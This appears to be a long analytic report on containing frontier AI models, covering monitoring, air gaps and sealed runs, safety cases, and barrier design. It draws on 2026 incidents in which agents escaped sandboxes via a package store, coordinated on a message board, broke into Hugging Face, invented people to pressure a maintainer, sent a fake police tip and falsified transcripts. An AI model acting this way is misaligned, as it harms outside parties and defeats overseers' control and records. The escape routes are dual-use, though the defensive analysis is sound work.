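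### Monitoring and outside support

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) describes how OpenAI monitors its models. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the agent's actions, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system surfacing a concern. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On this schedule, a run could continue for an hour after the first sign of trouble.

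Monitoring adds an estimated 20% or so to the compute used to run the model. That baseline excludes the compute reinforcement learning uses to adjust the model's weights, so the increase for a whole training run is smaller. If running the model took 60% of a training run's compute, for example, monitoring would add about 12% to the run. OpenAI says the overhead varies substantially between workloads.

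Monitoring complements isolation, and every mode bears its cost. OpenAI requires it for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol model. It extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools after deciding that the then-unreleased model might have critical cyber capabilities. SiliconANGLE suggested that OpenAI might have to raise its prices in the long term. Red-teaming is another recurring expense. In an October public statement that ETV Bharat quotes, OpenAI said it had reserved substantial compute to continue this testing.

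Stricter isolation reduces what a laboratory gets for this money. Paging works because on-call staff can look at an alert from wherever they are. An air-gapped system can run the same detectors inside the boundary, but the responders have to be inside too. Staffing one post for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, so keeping one responder from each of the three teams on site takes about 13 people, before holidays or illness. A laboratory with four separate air-gapped sites would need about 50, whereas one remote rota could cover four connected sites.

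In a sealed run, the laboratory pays for the same compute but loses the human judgement at the end. The detectors can stop the system but can't alert anyone, so automated investigators would have to decide by themselves whether an alarm was false. The laboratory would lose good work if they stopped the run too readily, and nobody would correct them if they were too tolerant.

Without outside connections, the operator also loses outside support. A chip supplier's engineer can't log in to diagnose a fault, and software that checks a licence or password with a server elsewhere may not start. OpenAI kept outside connections for authentication even after July, which suggests how inconvenient it is to do without them.

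Tighter networks also take up laboratories' staff time and make work slightly less convenient. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April, and had blocked most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI had removed some internal applications and restricted some people's access.

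### The delays of August 2026

OpenAI said in its August statement that meeting its new security standards "has incurred great cost and delays to frontier research." It gave no sum of money but described the delays.

OpenAI restored limited code execution for models fairly soon after the July incident. Its job-by-job review of the other workloads took longer because some needed changes before they could resume. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work, so some research was delayed longer than the rest.

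OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and used the time to harden and red-team its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned run was still on hold when it published the statement. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. Eleven days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and would pause internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Training stopped again for the last part of September, after another model gained internet access.

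Isolation accounts for only part of this. The August pause also served monitoring and alignment, and OpenAI doesn't say how much time each took. After a serious accident, OpenAI may also want to emphasise how much it is sacrificing. Still, a two-week gap in training and a queue of stopped jobs are fairly concrete, and OpenAI had commercial reasons to avoid both.

Much of the delay came from adding barriers to a research system built without them. Every job that relied on a shared service or a broad permission needed rework, so the effort grew with the number of jobs already running. A laboratory that isolated a new project from the start would avoid most of that effort, but it would still have recurring work, such as monitoring and keeping an offline environment up to date.

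### Why sealing costs the most

Nobody can use what a sealed system discovers until someone opens it, even if the discovery came on the first day. The other modes make work slower or less realistic, but people still get results while the system runs.

Sealing is particularly bad for development, which depends on noticing mistakes. Suppose a laboratory plans a 30-day run, and each attempt has a one-in-three chance of a fault that any observer would spot on the first day. With an air gap, staff can stop a faulty run after a day, fix it and start again, so they can expect to finish in 30.5 days. If the run is sealed, each faulty attempt lasts the full 30 days, and the expected time rises to 45. An automatic check could halt a faulty run early, but if operators open the machine only at a fixed time, so that the timing carries no message, they still wouldn't find out until the 30 days were over.

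With thirty one-day runs, the laboratory would discover the fault on the first evening. But it would lose some of the protection of sealing, because there would be 30 openings instead of one, and each opening lets out information that may be dangerous.

Isolation hinders work least when the calculation is long and the answer is small and checkable. If a system spends a week searching for a mathematical proof that a simple separate program can check, the researchers lose little by not watching. Isolation hinders a web agent most because its whole purpose is to act on things outside, and most commercial AI is closer to a web agent than to a proof search.

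### Do competing developers refuse heavy measures?

Babcock and colleagues expected the burden of containment measures to determine which ones developers adopted. They wrote that the containment proposals of the time, mostly heavy, seemed too burdensome for competitive projects. They thought that AI research in 2016, when human-level AI still required breakthroughs, did not need more than light measures and that developers were unlikely to adopt more. They also expected light containment to be insufficient for AI that had demonstrated self-improvement.

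By 2026 the leading companies had adopted medium measures on the 2016 scale. OpenAI had accepted an offline training environment, substantial monitoring costs and weeks of delay. Anthropic had moved engineers away from its products. According to The Vanguard USA, it also began limiting its newest models' live internet access two weeks before OpenAI announced its own policy. The pauses were severe but temporary, and some research continued during them.

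This doesn't contradict the paper's forecast about light measures, which applied only to the research of its day. The broader expectation about heavy measures has held up so far. Neither company announced it would seal its frontier training or restrict its models to multiple-choice answers, and OpenAI chose a design that kept browsers, code and remote monitoring.

Competition probably explains part of this. When OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic did not follow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented behaviour that might require a pause, and observed that neither company was stopping. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) noted that Anthropic had weakened an earlier commitment to pause development in response to what its models could do. Yet both companies restricted live internet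 access within the same month. A likely reason is that a company can keep training offline, whereas a pause gives its competitors time to catch up.

OpenAI introduced its strictest controls after its models had broken into other organisations' systems. IANS reports that similar conduct by Claude, including on US government websites, prompted a White House directive to AI companies to secure their systems. The evidence is limited to two companies over a few months, but it suggests that after an accident, a developer will accept moderately burdensome controls that it would have resisted before.

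Adler wants to remove the competitive disadvantage of acting alone. Now a cofounder of the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, he told Fortune in September that the temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier." If every competitor faced the same restrictions, even a heavy measure would not put any of them behind the others. They would all still lose the use of their systems while the measure lasted, so its length matters as well as its severity, and a company that would never seal a model for a year might agree to seal it for a day.

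## Decide whether the system should start sealed

Under the default-sealed principle, a high-stakes system starts with every channel closed, and anyone who wants to open one must justify each opening separately. For example, a good reason to read the system's results doesn't justify sending it prompts, and permission to load one update doesn't cover the next.

Under this principle, anyone who wants to open a channel must justify it, but there is no minimum time the system must stay sealed. A laboratory with a good enough reason could open a channel within the hour.

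### A security rule from 1975

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, 1975) lists fail-safe defaults as a design principle for shared computers. Under this principle, a computer should refuse access unless somebody has granted it. The alternative is to allow everything except what a list forbids.

They compare two mistakes a designer can make. If the designer leaves out a permission, the computer turns away a legitimate user, who complains, and someone fixes it, whereas a missing prohibition lets the wrong person in, quite possibly without anyone noticing.

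The default-sealed principle extends this rule from files and programs to conversations and results. However, refusing by default works only where something checks each request. Side channels such as fan noise can leak information without any request, so a laboratory has to block them physically or in the design of the machine.

### Nobody knows what an untested model can do

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) describes how a developer might show that a model cannot cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A red team lists plans by which the model or its users could cause one. It then designs substitute tasks that the model should be able to do if it could carry out those plans, and checks that the model fails them even after extra training on them.

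All of this requires running the model, so a developer can't make the argument on the first day. The argument is also weak later on, because it requires a red team nearly as good as real attackers at thinking of plans. Clymer and colleagues doubt that the red team would find the best supporting software for every task.

Experience with earlier models offers some guidance, but it can go out of date. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used to give them open internet access in some of its cyber tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that it had judged the risk of doing so acceptable for earlier generations and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

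One objection is that ability is the wrong thing to worry about, because a well-aligned model wouldn't attack anyone even if it could. The blogger thezvi argues in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* that the incidents of summer 2026 involved failures of alignment, infrastructure and supervision, and that the alignment failure was the most important. On this view, an AI fails the test when it tries to attack a target it should know is real, whether or not it succeeds. In one of the Anthropic incidents, the model realised that its target was real and stopped by itself.

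Thezvi is right that an escape attempt is a failure even if the barrier holds, so the laboratory should record a failed alignment test as well as a successful barrier. But the laboratory still has to decide what to do before it has good evidence of alignment, which is when OpenAI relies most on sandboxing. Isolation gives researchers time to fix alignment, and they shouldn't use that time for anything less important.

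### The tests can do harm themselves

Babcock and colleagues warned in 2016 that tests of dangerous systems might be dangerous. AISI's experience ten years later is a good example. It ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models on two simulated networks. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers, which detect and block misuse, to measure the models' full ability under conditions like those of a capable human attacker.

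In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

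AISI had expected the agents to use the internet to download tools. The problem began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. It stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

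AISI had opened the channel itself, so the agents had not escaped from anything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's own incidents, in which Claude models reached the internet because of a misconfiguration. Under a stricter default, AISI would have had to justify opening the channel before the test. It has since adopted such a rule for one channel, internet access, which staff will have to actively justify. It is also adding monitoring that can block actions during a run, and checks to confirm that agents can solve each task by the intended route. In some of the 122 runs, faulty instructions had led the agent to believe that it couldn't.

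AISI's reason for opening the channel is also an objection to sealing. Evaluators who test a model on a disconnected machine may learn little about how it behaves when it can reach real people. Clymer and colleagues call the general problem distribution shift, meaning that people use a system in a different setting from the one evaluators tested it in.

How much this matters depends on what the test is for. A sealed test can measure quite well whether a model can find a flaw in a program, because the program behaves the same way in isolation. It is much worse at showing whether the model would leave a real company alone, because a model that detects it can't reach anyone has no real target to leave alone.

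Live access doesn't fully solve this either. AISI couldn't establish when its agents understood that their actions were real, or to what extent they believed they were in a fictional test. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* quotes Anthropic explaining that it had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. Attacks by a model that believes this are ambiguous evidence of what it would do if it knew its actions were real.

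The objection is therefore a good reason to run realistic tests eventually, but not to run them first. The laboratory can use a sealed test of the model's abilities to find out how much damage it could do in a live test of its behaviour, and so how strict the controls on that live test should be.

### A leak cannot be recalled

Once somebody has copied the weights, the developer can't get the copy back. Messages and files can also outlast the run that produced them. One of AISI's agents left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used them.

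Harm can also continue for a long time before anyone knows about it. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude submitted the invented tip about a homicide case to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and that Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September. The police department called the delay unacceptable. If the tip had got past the spam filter, investigators could have followed it for ten weeks.

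Starting sealed prevents such leaks only if the channel really is closed, so one objection is that isolation creates false confidence. In Anthropic's evaluations, staff believed the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on 23 July 2026, stopped all cyber evaluations that day and identified three incidents the next. The review missed a set of transcripts from other connected runs, which Anthropic found in August, along with a fourth incident from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found only the same four incidents.

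Confidence in a barrier can also lead people to remove other protections. Business Standard reports that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were running without their usual guardrails because OpenAI had intended them to stay in a sandbox. Suppose a model would cause harm in 1% of connected runs with its safeguards on and in 20% with them off. If a laboratory turns them off because it trusts a barrier that has a 5% chance of being misconfigured, the risk is 0.20 × 0.05 = 1%, the same as running the model connected with its safeguards on.

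Good monitoring only partly solves this. When a model got out of OpenAI's offline environment on 20 September, the monitoring system detected it within 15 minutes, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026). The automatic stop did not work as planned, and staff cancelled the run by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI added blocks in two independent layers, but outside evaluators have not verified all of its fixes, Diario TI reports.

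I take false confidence to be the most serious of the objections, though it counts against trusting a seal rather than against having one.

 A laboratory should keep its other safeguards running inside the seal, unless the test is meant to measure what the model does without them.

### The laboratory can open a closed channel later

A laboratory that closes a channel unnecessarily loses time but can open it later, whereas opening a channel that should have stayed closed may be impossible to correct. This is the main reason to start with channels closed when nobody knows which mistake is more likely.

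Waiting still does harm, some of it permanent. If a model could help find a treatment, patients who needed it during the delay don't get that time back. The principle limits this harm by allowing each channel to open as soon as someone can justify it, so a laboratory doesn't have to keep the system fully sealed for a whole project.

Competitors make the objection harder to answer. Besides Adler's doubt about isolating alone, there is a risk that a careless company overtakes a careful one and builds the same system with fewer precautions.

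That is a strong argument against sealing a model for months but a weak one against sealing it for a day, because a 24-hour sealed evaluation adds only about half a per cent to a six-month project. The pause after OpenAI's September incident lasted almost two weeks, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. A sealed day beforehand might not have prevented that incident, but a short seal delays a project far less than an accident can.

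### Does the argument justify a seal or only an air gap?

These four steps make a stronger case for an air gap than for a seal. The OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents of 2026 all involved network connections, which an air gap would have removed. To justify a seal as well, a laboratory needs reason to think the AI could do serious harm through the people who talk to it.

AISI's agent provides some evidence. It tried to deceive a maintainer because deception seemed useful for its task, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone. But the maintainer wasn't fooled, and one failed attempt doesn't show that a trained operator would be in danger. The case for a full seal is strongest in the first runs of a model whose persuasive and hacking abilities nobody has measured, particularly if its safeguards are off.

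A sealed system produces no evidence that anyone can read, so its behaviour can't justify opening it for the first time. The laboratory has to justify the first opening by how little information the channel can carry. For example, it might start with a few yes/no answers, after vetting every possible combination of them. Evidence about the AI itself can support later openings.

### How isolation rates in a safety case

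A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments it might contain into four kinds: that the AI is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it from causing one, that it is trustworthy, or that credible AI advisers consider it safe. Isolation is a control measure, so a developer who relies on it assumes that the AI might try its best available plan and argues that the plan would fail.

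The paper rates each argument on three scales, and isolation does well on two of them. It is rated strong on practicality, meaning a developer could make the argument soon and without much new research, because people already know how to disconnect a machine. This rating doesn't measure expense, so it is compatible with Babcock and colleagues' view that strict containment is a heavy burden.

Isolation also has high maximum strength, meaning that at its best the argument could give an evaluator a lot of confidence. If a system really can't influence anything outside a room, it can't cause a catastrophe there, so the evaluator doesn't need to understand its goals.

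The weak rating is for scalability, which is how far the argument applies to very powerful AI. A control argument needs a red team that can find the AI's best plan, and people become less able to do this as the AI surpasses them at finding flaws. OpenAI addresses this by using its own strongest models as the red team. This helps the search keep up with the models, but it works only if those models report everything they find.

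Isolation also limits how useful a system can be. The more powerful the system, the more of its value lies in work that requires exchanging a lot of information with the outside world, so isolation suits testing better than long-term use.

### A break-even calculation

For ordinary harm, a laboratory can compare the cost of isolation with the losses it prevents. AISI's figures give a rough rate of 10 bad runs in 122, or about 8.2%. Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that isolation would prevent 90% of such cases and cost $50,000 a run.

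Cases prevented per run: 0.90 × 10/122 ≈ 0.074

Break-even harm per case: $50,000 ÷ 0.074 ≈ $680,000

Isolation is worth its cost if the average bad run does more than about $680,000 of harm. This break-even point varies widely by model. Mythos 5 had nine bad runs in 43, so its break-even is about $265,000. GPT-5.6 Sol had one in 35, so its break-even is about $1.9 million. The other five models had none in 44 runs.

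These rates are uncertain because faulty instructions affected some runs, and the runs weren't independent, since some agents used what an earlier one had left behind. A laboratory also pays the $50,000 itself, while an unrelated company may suffer most of the damage, so a laboratory that considers only its own costs will isolate too little.

This calculation fails for rare catastrophes. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, so the average observed loss would be close to zero and isolation would never seem worth buying. But if one connected run in 100,000 causes a $100 billion loss, that adds $1 million to the expected cost of every run, or about $12 million for each bad run. A series of 122 runs would have about a 99.9% chance of containing no such event, so the evaluator would almost certainly leave out the largest part of the expected cost.

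More testing doesn't help much. If 122 runs pass without a catastrophe, the chance of one could still be as high as 2.4% per run, at 95% confidence. Clymer and colleagues mention 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe over a whole period of deployment. Showing that the chance is below 0.1% for even a single run would take about 3,000 runs without a catastrophe, and the tests themselves could cause one.

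The 90% figure is also doubtful here, because isolation that stops nine out of ten ordinary attempts may stop far fewer of the attempts that matter most, which would probably come from the most capable models. Some losses also can't sensibly be priced, because nobody could pay for them or repair them. For these, a laboratory should set a maximum acceptable probability and check whether the barrier keeps the risk below it, regardless of the average loss.

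### What the laboratories have adopted

Under OpenAI's rule of October 2026, models work without the live internet during frontier training and most evaluation until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Campbell quotes that phrase and notes that OpenAI didn't describe the improvements. IANS (2026) adds that limits on an agent's access must hold even when the agent makes sustained, sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

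Anthropic acted first by restricting live internet access. The New Indian Express reports that the restriction applies to Anthropic's newest models, while The Tribune and Search Engine Journal report that it covers all internal evaluations. It lasts until Anthropic can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. Anthropic says its new blocking tools stopped every case it had reported, but they may still miss new kinds of cases.

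The table compares these policies with the principle. It includes AISI's new rule, which comes closest to the principle in its wording.

| Policy | Closed at the start | Still open | What would open more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default-sealed principle | Every channel | Nothing | A separate justification for each channel |
| OpenAI, frontier training | Live internet | Prompts, results, monitoring, approved contact between agents | Safeguards good enough to justify wider access |
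| Anthropic, internal evaluations | Live internet | Prompts, results, transcripts | Evidence that safeguards and monitoring are reliable |
| AISI, cyber evaluations | Internet access | Prompts, results, monitoring | An active justification for internet access |

All three organisations keep their systems offline by default, but not sealed by default. Network connections now have to be justified, but staff still routinely converse with the models and read their results. TechCentral.ie reports that OpenAI considers complete isolation currently unfeasible because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections.

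OpenAI comes closer to the principle in what it asks for before training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an aspiration. ETV Bharat quotes a later statement that intensive red-teaming is now part of the safety cases OpenAI uses to decide whether training can proceed. Under this approach, whoever wants the run to continue has to justify it as a whole. A laboratory that seals systems by default would also require them to justify each of the run's connections.

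The White House directive calls for securing AI systems in a much broader sense than keeping them offline, and it falls well short of requiring them to be sealed.

### Choosing by stage and capability

A laboratory can apply the principle without sealing everything for long. The table gives the loosest mode a laboratory could reasonably justify at the start of each stage, depending on test results. These are judgements, and some are stricter than current practice.

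| Stage | Tests show little dangerous ability | Nobody has tested it | Tests show it could do severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Filtered network | Offline environment, with sealed tests of saved copies | Air-gapped |
| Evaluation | Filtered network | Sealed first | Sealed first, then air-gapped |
| Internal use | Filtered network | Not yet | Air-gapped, for chosen tasks |
| Release | Live access with monitoring | Not yet | Only with safeguards that work without isolation |

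Training is hard to seal because engineers need to see faults as they occur. That need is easy to justify, so the channel that carries measurements to staff will usually be among the first to open. During pre-training the model has no tools and no contact with anyone, so its other channels can stay closed with little disruption. The danger grows in reinforcement learning, when the model is trained on tasks that involve code and tools. A laboratory can periodically save a copy of the model and test it under seal for a few hours, then tighten the training environment if the copy is more capable than expected.

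The air gap for training a dangerous model is the entry most open to dispute, given OpenAI's view of what is feasible. A laboratory that can't manage it should at least write down why each remaining connection is necessary. It should look most closely at the metrics, logging and authentication services that OpenAI's red team exploited.

Evaluation is the best time to seal a system, because the runs can be short, the tasks are known in advance, and a score is very little data to take out. It is also when laboratories most often switch safeguards off. If the sealed test shows little dangerous ability, the laboratory can move on to more realistic tests fairly quickly, but if it shows a lot, those tests need a more restricted connection to the outside and someone monitoring them.

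In internal use, employees give the model practical work, often with access to the company's own code. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, and it monitors all internal uses that involve tools. If a model could do severe harm, a laboratory might allow it to do jobs with small, checkable answers on an air-gapped machine while continuing to study its alignment.

A developer can't keep a model isolated after releasing it, because customers will connect it to whatever they like. The developer therefore has to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that the remaining controls are sufficient, or that the model is trustworthy. A developer that can't show any of these should hold the model back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

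## Build the barrier

After choosing a mode, a laboratory has to decide where the boundary runs, which services go inside it, and whether software, dedicated hardware or physical disconnection will enforce it. It makes sense to settle these in that order, because a service in the wrong place can give a system a way out through even a very strong barrier, as happened when OpenAI's agents got out in July 2026.

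### Where the boundary runs

The narrowest practical boundary surrounds the sandbox where an agent's code runs. OpenAI's own report, the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), describes a research environment that worked this way. Each run got its own sandbox with a command line, a browser and a way to install software, and OpenAI controlled network access separately. OpenAI intended some jobs to run without internet access or tools, while others needed limited browsing or package installation.

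A boundary this narrow relies on the sandbox software, and it usually fails when code inside the sandbox takes over the computer hosting it. On 9 July, two agents independently took control of the virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a real one) around their sandbox. One then tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls, a second boundary, blocked that attempt, but the agent later got past them through a shared service.

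A wider boundary surrounds a whole cluster, the group of linked machines that train or run a model. It can survive the loss of any one machine, but an agent that escapes its sandbox has a whole network to explore. The boundary fails when something inside it needs the outside world. The widest boundary also includes the building and the staff, and it tends to fail through what people carry in and out.

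A laboratory can nest these boundaries, which Babcock and colleagues recommended in 2016 as defence in depth. In their design, an AI can attack an outer layer only after breaking the inner ones, and detectors in the outer layers give staff time to shut it down before it gets further. Their diagram of a sample system also shows two routes that skip several layers, both through the AI's own outputs. For example, if an engineer copies code the AI has written onto an office laptop and runs it there, the sandbox does not contain that code. The laboratory therefore also needs to review whatever crosses the boundary.

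The weights need their own boundary, so that an agent that breaks out of the sandbox doesn't reach a network where it can read them. After the incident, OpenAI moved the affected models' weights to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original research locations, and began changing the keys that protect the weights.

### Which services sit inside it

The package store that OpenAI gave its agents was Artifactory, made by JFrog. OpenAI ran it on its own machines so that the sandboxes wouldn't contact public package sites directly. The store had its own internet connection to download packages it lacked.

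OpenAI believed this arrangement reduced outside access, and it had tested the sandbox. But an agent with no direct connection could still use a machine that had one. The isolation therefore depended on the store rejecting everything except legitimate package requests, and the store was ordinary commercial software that nobody had designed to contain an AI.

Agents began testing it in the spring. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in a training run an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on online files the agent couldn't reach. The agent tried to reach them through the store and failed, but left a file behind. Four days later, another agent left a note in the store asking other agents for a file it needed. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. By 26 May, agents were using the store to reach the internet.

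An internal team saw some of this at about that time, but OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with the first July alarm weren't aware of the message board or its significance. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that this was one of several warning signs the company missed or failed to act on. Another came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation that was using the store as a message board and a way into the network, and the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

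On 4 July the store crashed under the agents' traffic. Investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline, removed the login that many jobs shared, blocked the vulnerable routes it knew about and built a new copy. The company resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

OpenAI had fixed the flaws it found but kept the design that made such flaws dangerous, so the new copy could still connect to the internet. It came online early on 6 July, and less than 47 hours later agents were using it to reach outside sites.

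METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated what happened next. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them fully isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them used a new message board in the store and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

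The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They did this using passwords and access keys that other people had exposed online, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July but did not know who was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and OpenAI connected the alert to the break-in the next day, 55 days after agents first got internet access through the store.

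METR's figures are approximate. Its team spent six days on OpenAI's premises, relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to read the transcripts, and didn't check OpenAI's separate report. But the main numbers come from a copy of the message board, and the two accounts agree on the basic design problem. METR points out that the store wasn't designed to keep its users' activity separate, so agents could notice others installing packages even before any of them tried to communicate.

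Broken tasks caused much of the activity. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Removing impossible tasks, or rewarding agents for reporting them, would have reduced the number of agents that spent days looking for a way through the barrier, though it wouldn't have strengthened the barrier itself.

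A package store with no internet connection of its own, which staff fill in advance, would have closed this route to the internet, but jobs would have stopped whenever they needed a package that someone had forgotten to add. OpenAI eventually removed Artifactory from the research environment.

### No single failure may open a way out

On 18 August OpenAI announced a broader requirement for jobs on the cluster that it considers high-risk or doesn't trust. Compromising a single job or supporting service must not be enough to give access to the internet or to other internal networks.

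A designer can check a plan against this requirement with little more than a drawing. The designer lists every service the AI can reach, assumes the AI has taken full control of one of them, and traces everything that service can connect to, then repeats this for each of the others. The package store would have failed this check on the first pass, even if no one had known of a flaw in it.

OpenAI's technical report describes how the company is trying to meet the requirement. High-risk jobs run inside virtual machines, with one set of network controls around the sandbox and another around the cluster. Technical controls stop the jobs from reaching the internet, even indirectly, but the jobs are allowed to use a service that holds cached pages. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services the jobs still depend on.

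The new design should also prevent workloads from changing their own boundary. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and created new public entry points, which could have exposed some internal systems to internet traffic. Whoever administers a software boundary can change it, so the controls need to be somewhere a cluster administrator can't reach.

A second layer helps much less if one mistake can disable both. Suppose each layer has a 5% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. If there is also a 1% chance that a single error, such as a leaked administrator password, disables both, the total rises to about 1.25%. That is five times as high, and most of it comes from that single error. A third layer with the same 5% failure rate and the same password would only lower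 the total to about 1%.

The requirement was about a month old when a configuration mistake let another model out on 20 September, so OpenAI apparently hadn't yet applied it everywhere.

### Six requirements, and how many an air gap meets

Cutting the package store's connection would have protected Hugging Face but done little about the message board, because agents would still have shared a store. The six requirements Babcock and colleagues set for a container in 2016 are useful as a specification because most of them don't concern the internet. The table compares them with an air gap and with what happened at OpenAI.

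| Requirement | What the barrier must do | Does an air gap meet it? | OpenAI's experience in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unintended channels | Let developers know exactly what the AI interacts with, and prevent everything else | Partly | Agents reached the internet through the package store |
| Trustworthy logs | Record what the AI really did, outside its direct control | No | Agents falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated |
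| Reliable checks | Shut the AI down if it goes out of bounds, using checks it can't remove | No | The alert of 27 June didn't lead anyone to stop the run |
| Reproducibility | Give the same result whenever the same inputs go in | No | Results could depend on what other agents had left in the store |
| Secure reset | Return the hardware to a clean state after each test | No | Agents found and used keys left over from earlier activity |
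| Test isolation | Stop simultaneous tests from communicating | No | About 1,200 agents used the message board |

An air gap meets part of one requirement, because it removes network links but doesn't stop an AI from reading deleted files on a disk or storing information for the next test. An air-gapped version of OpenAI's cluster would probably have kept the agents away from Hugging Face but still let them organise themselves, take over the research machines and tamper with the records.

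The falsified transcripts show why logs need their own protection. The agents wrongly believed that the evaluation's scorer would read their transcripts to check how they found an answer, so they looked for ways to edit them. In some places they made one command look like another. METR saw only small-scale cases, but a researcher who used those transcripts to judge the model would have relied on a record the model had partly altered. A better source is a separate machine that observes the commands from outside the sandbox and that the sandbox can't write to.

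OpenAI's trouble with the reset continued after its first repair. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model regained administrator access with signing material that earlier agents had left in a part of the store that anyone could read. The leftover files were enough, even without a program left running in the store. To reset the service, the laboratory has to rebuild it from a clean copy, change every key the service held and carry over none of the stored data, not just delete accounts and patch flaws.

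The simplest way to isolate tests is to give each run a private, read-only copy of the packages it needs and destroy the copy afterwards. This uses more storage and slows setup, but it also makes runs easier to reproduce because a later run starts with exactly the same files. Runs with separate copies can still share hardware, though, and in October OpenAI's red team found that agents could still signal each other through side channels.

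In 2016, Babcock and colleagues knew of no software that met all six requirements. They thought engineers could build such software mostly from existing techniques, with a few new components.

### Software rules, dedicated hardware or physical disconnection

A laboratory can enforce the same boundary in different ways, and it will usually combine them.

| Enforcement | What it relies on | How it typically fails |
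|---|---|---|
| Software rules | Correct code and correct settings | An unknown flaw, or a setting that someone changed |
| Dedicated hardware | The physical limits of the device, and its being the only route | A second connection around the device |
| Physical disconnection | Staff keeping machines unconnected and controlling what they carry | Someone plugs something in |

Software is the cheapest and most selective barrier. Its weakest form relies on the programming language. A program that contains no network instructions shouldn't be able to open a connection, however capable it is. But Babcock and colleagues note that much real-world code is written in languages such as C++, in which common bugs can corrupt a program's memory in ways an attacker can exploit. Safer languages reduce this problem but don't eliminate it, because their programs often call older code and because some calculations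 can make the memory chips produce errors.

Operating-system sandboxes are stricter and let a program use only the files and other resources on a list. Virtual machines go further and give the program a whole imitation computer. Both are worth using, but both have had serious flaws. The July agents found flaws that the package store's maker hadn't known about, so the absence of known flaws is weak evidence that software will contain a capable AI.

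Dedicated hardware can enforce some restrictions that would otherwise depend on software. A one-way transfer device, or data diode, typically has a light source on one side and a light sensor on the other, with no path back. No bug or wrong setting can make the sensor transmit. But most network software relies on replies confirming that data has arrived. Engineers have to add a program on each side that works without replies, and the sender gets no confirmation that a file got through.

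If the device points inward, staff can load patches and packages, and the AI can't use the link to send anything out. If it points outward, staff can watch the run from elsewhere and nobody can use the link to send the AI instructions, but the AI can send data out as fast as the link allows. A laboratory that installs one device in each direction has a two-way connection again, though a slower and more controllable one.

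Hardware can also limit how fast data can leave. A link that can physically carry only 1,000 bits a second would take about 250 years to send a terabyte of weights, but 16 seconds to send a page of 2,000 characters.

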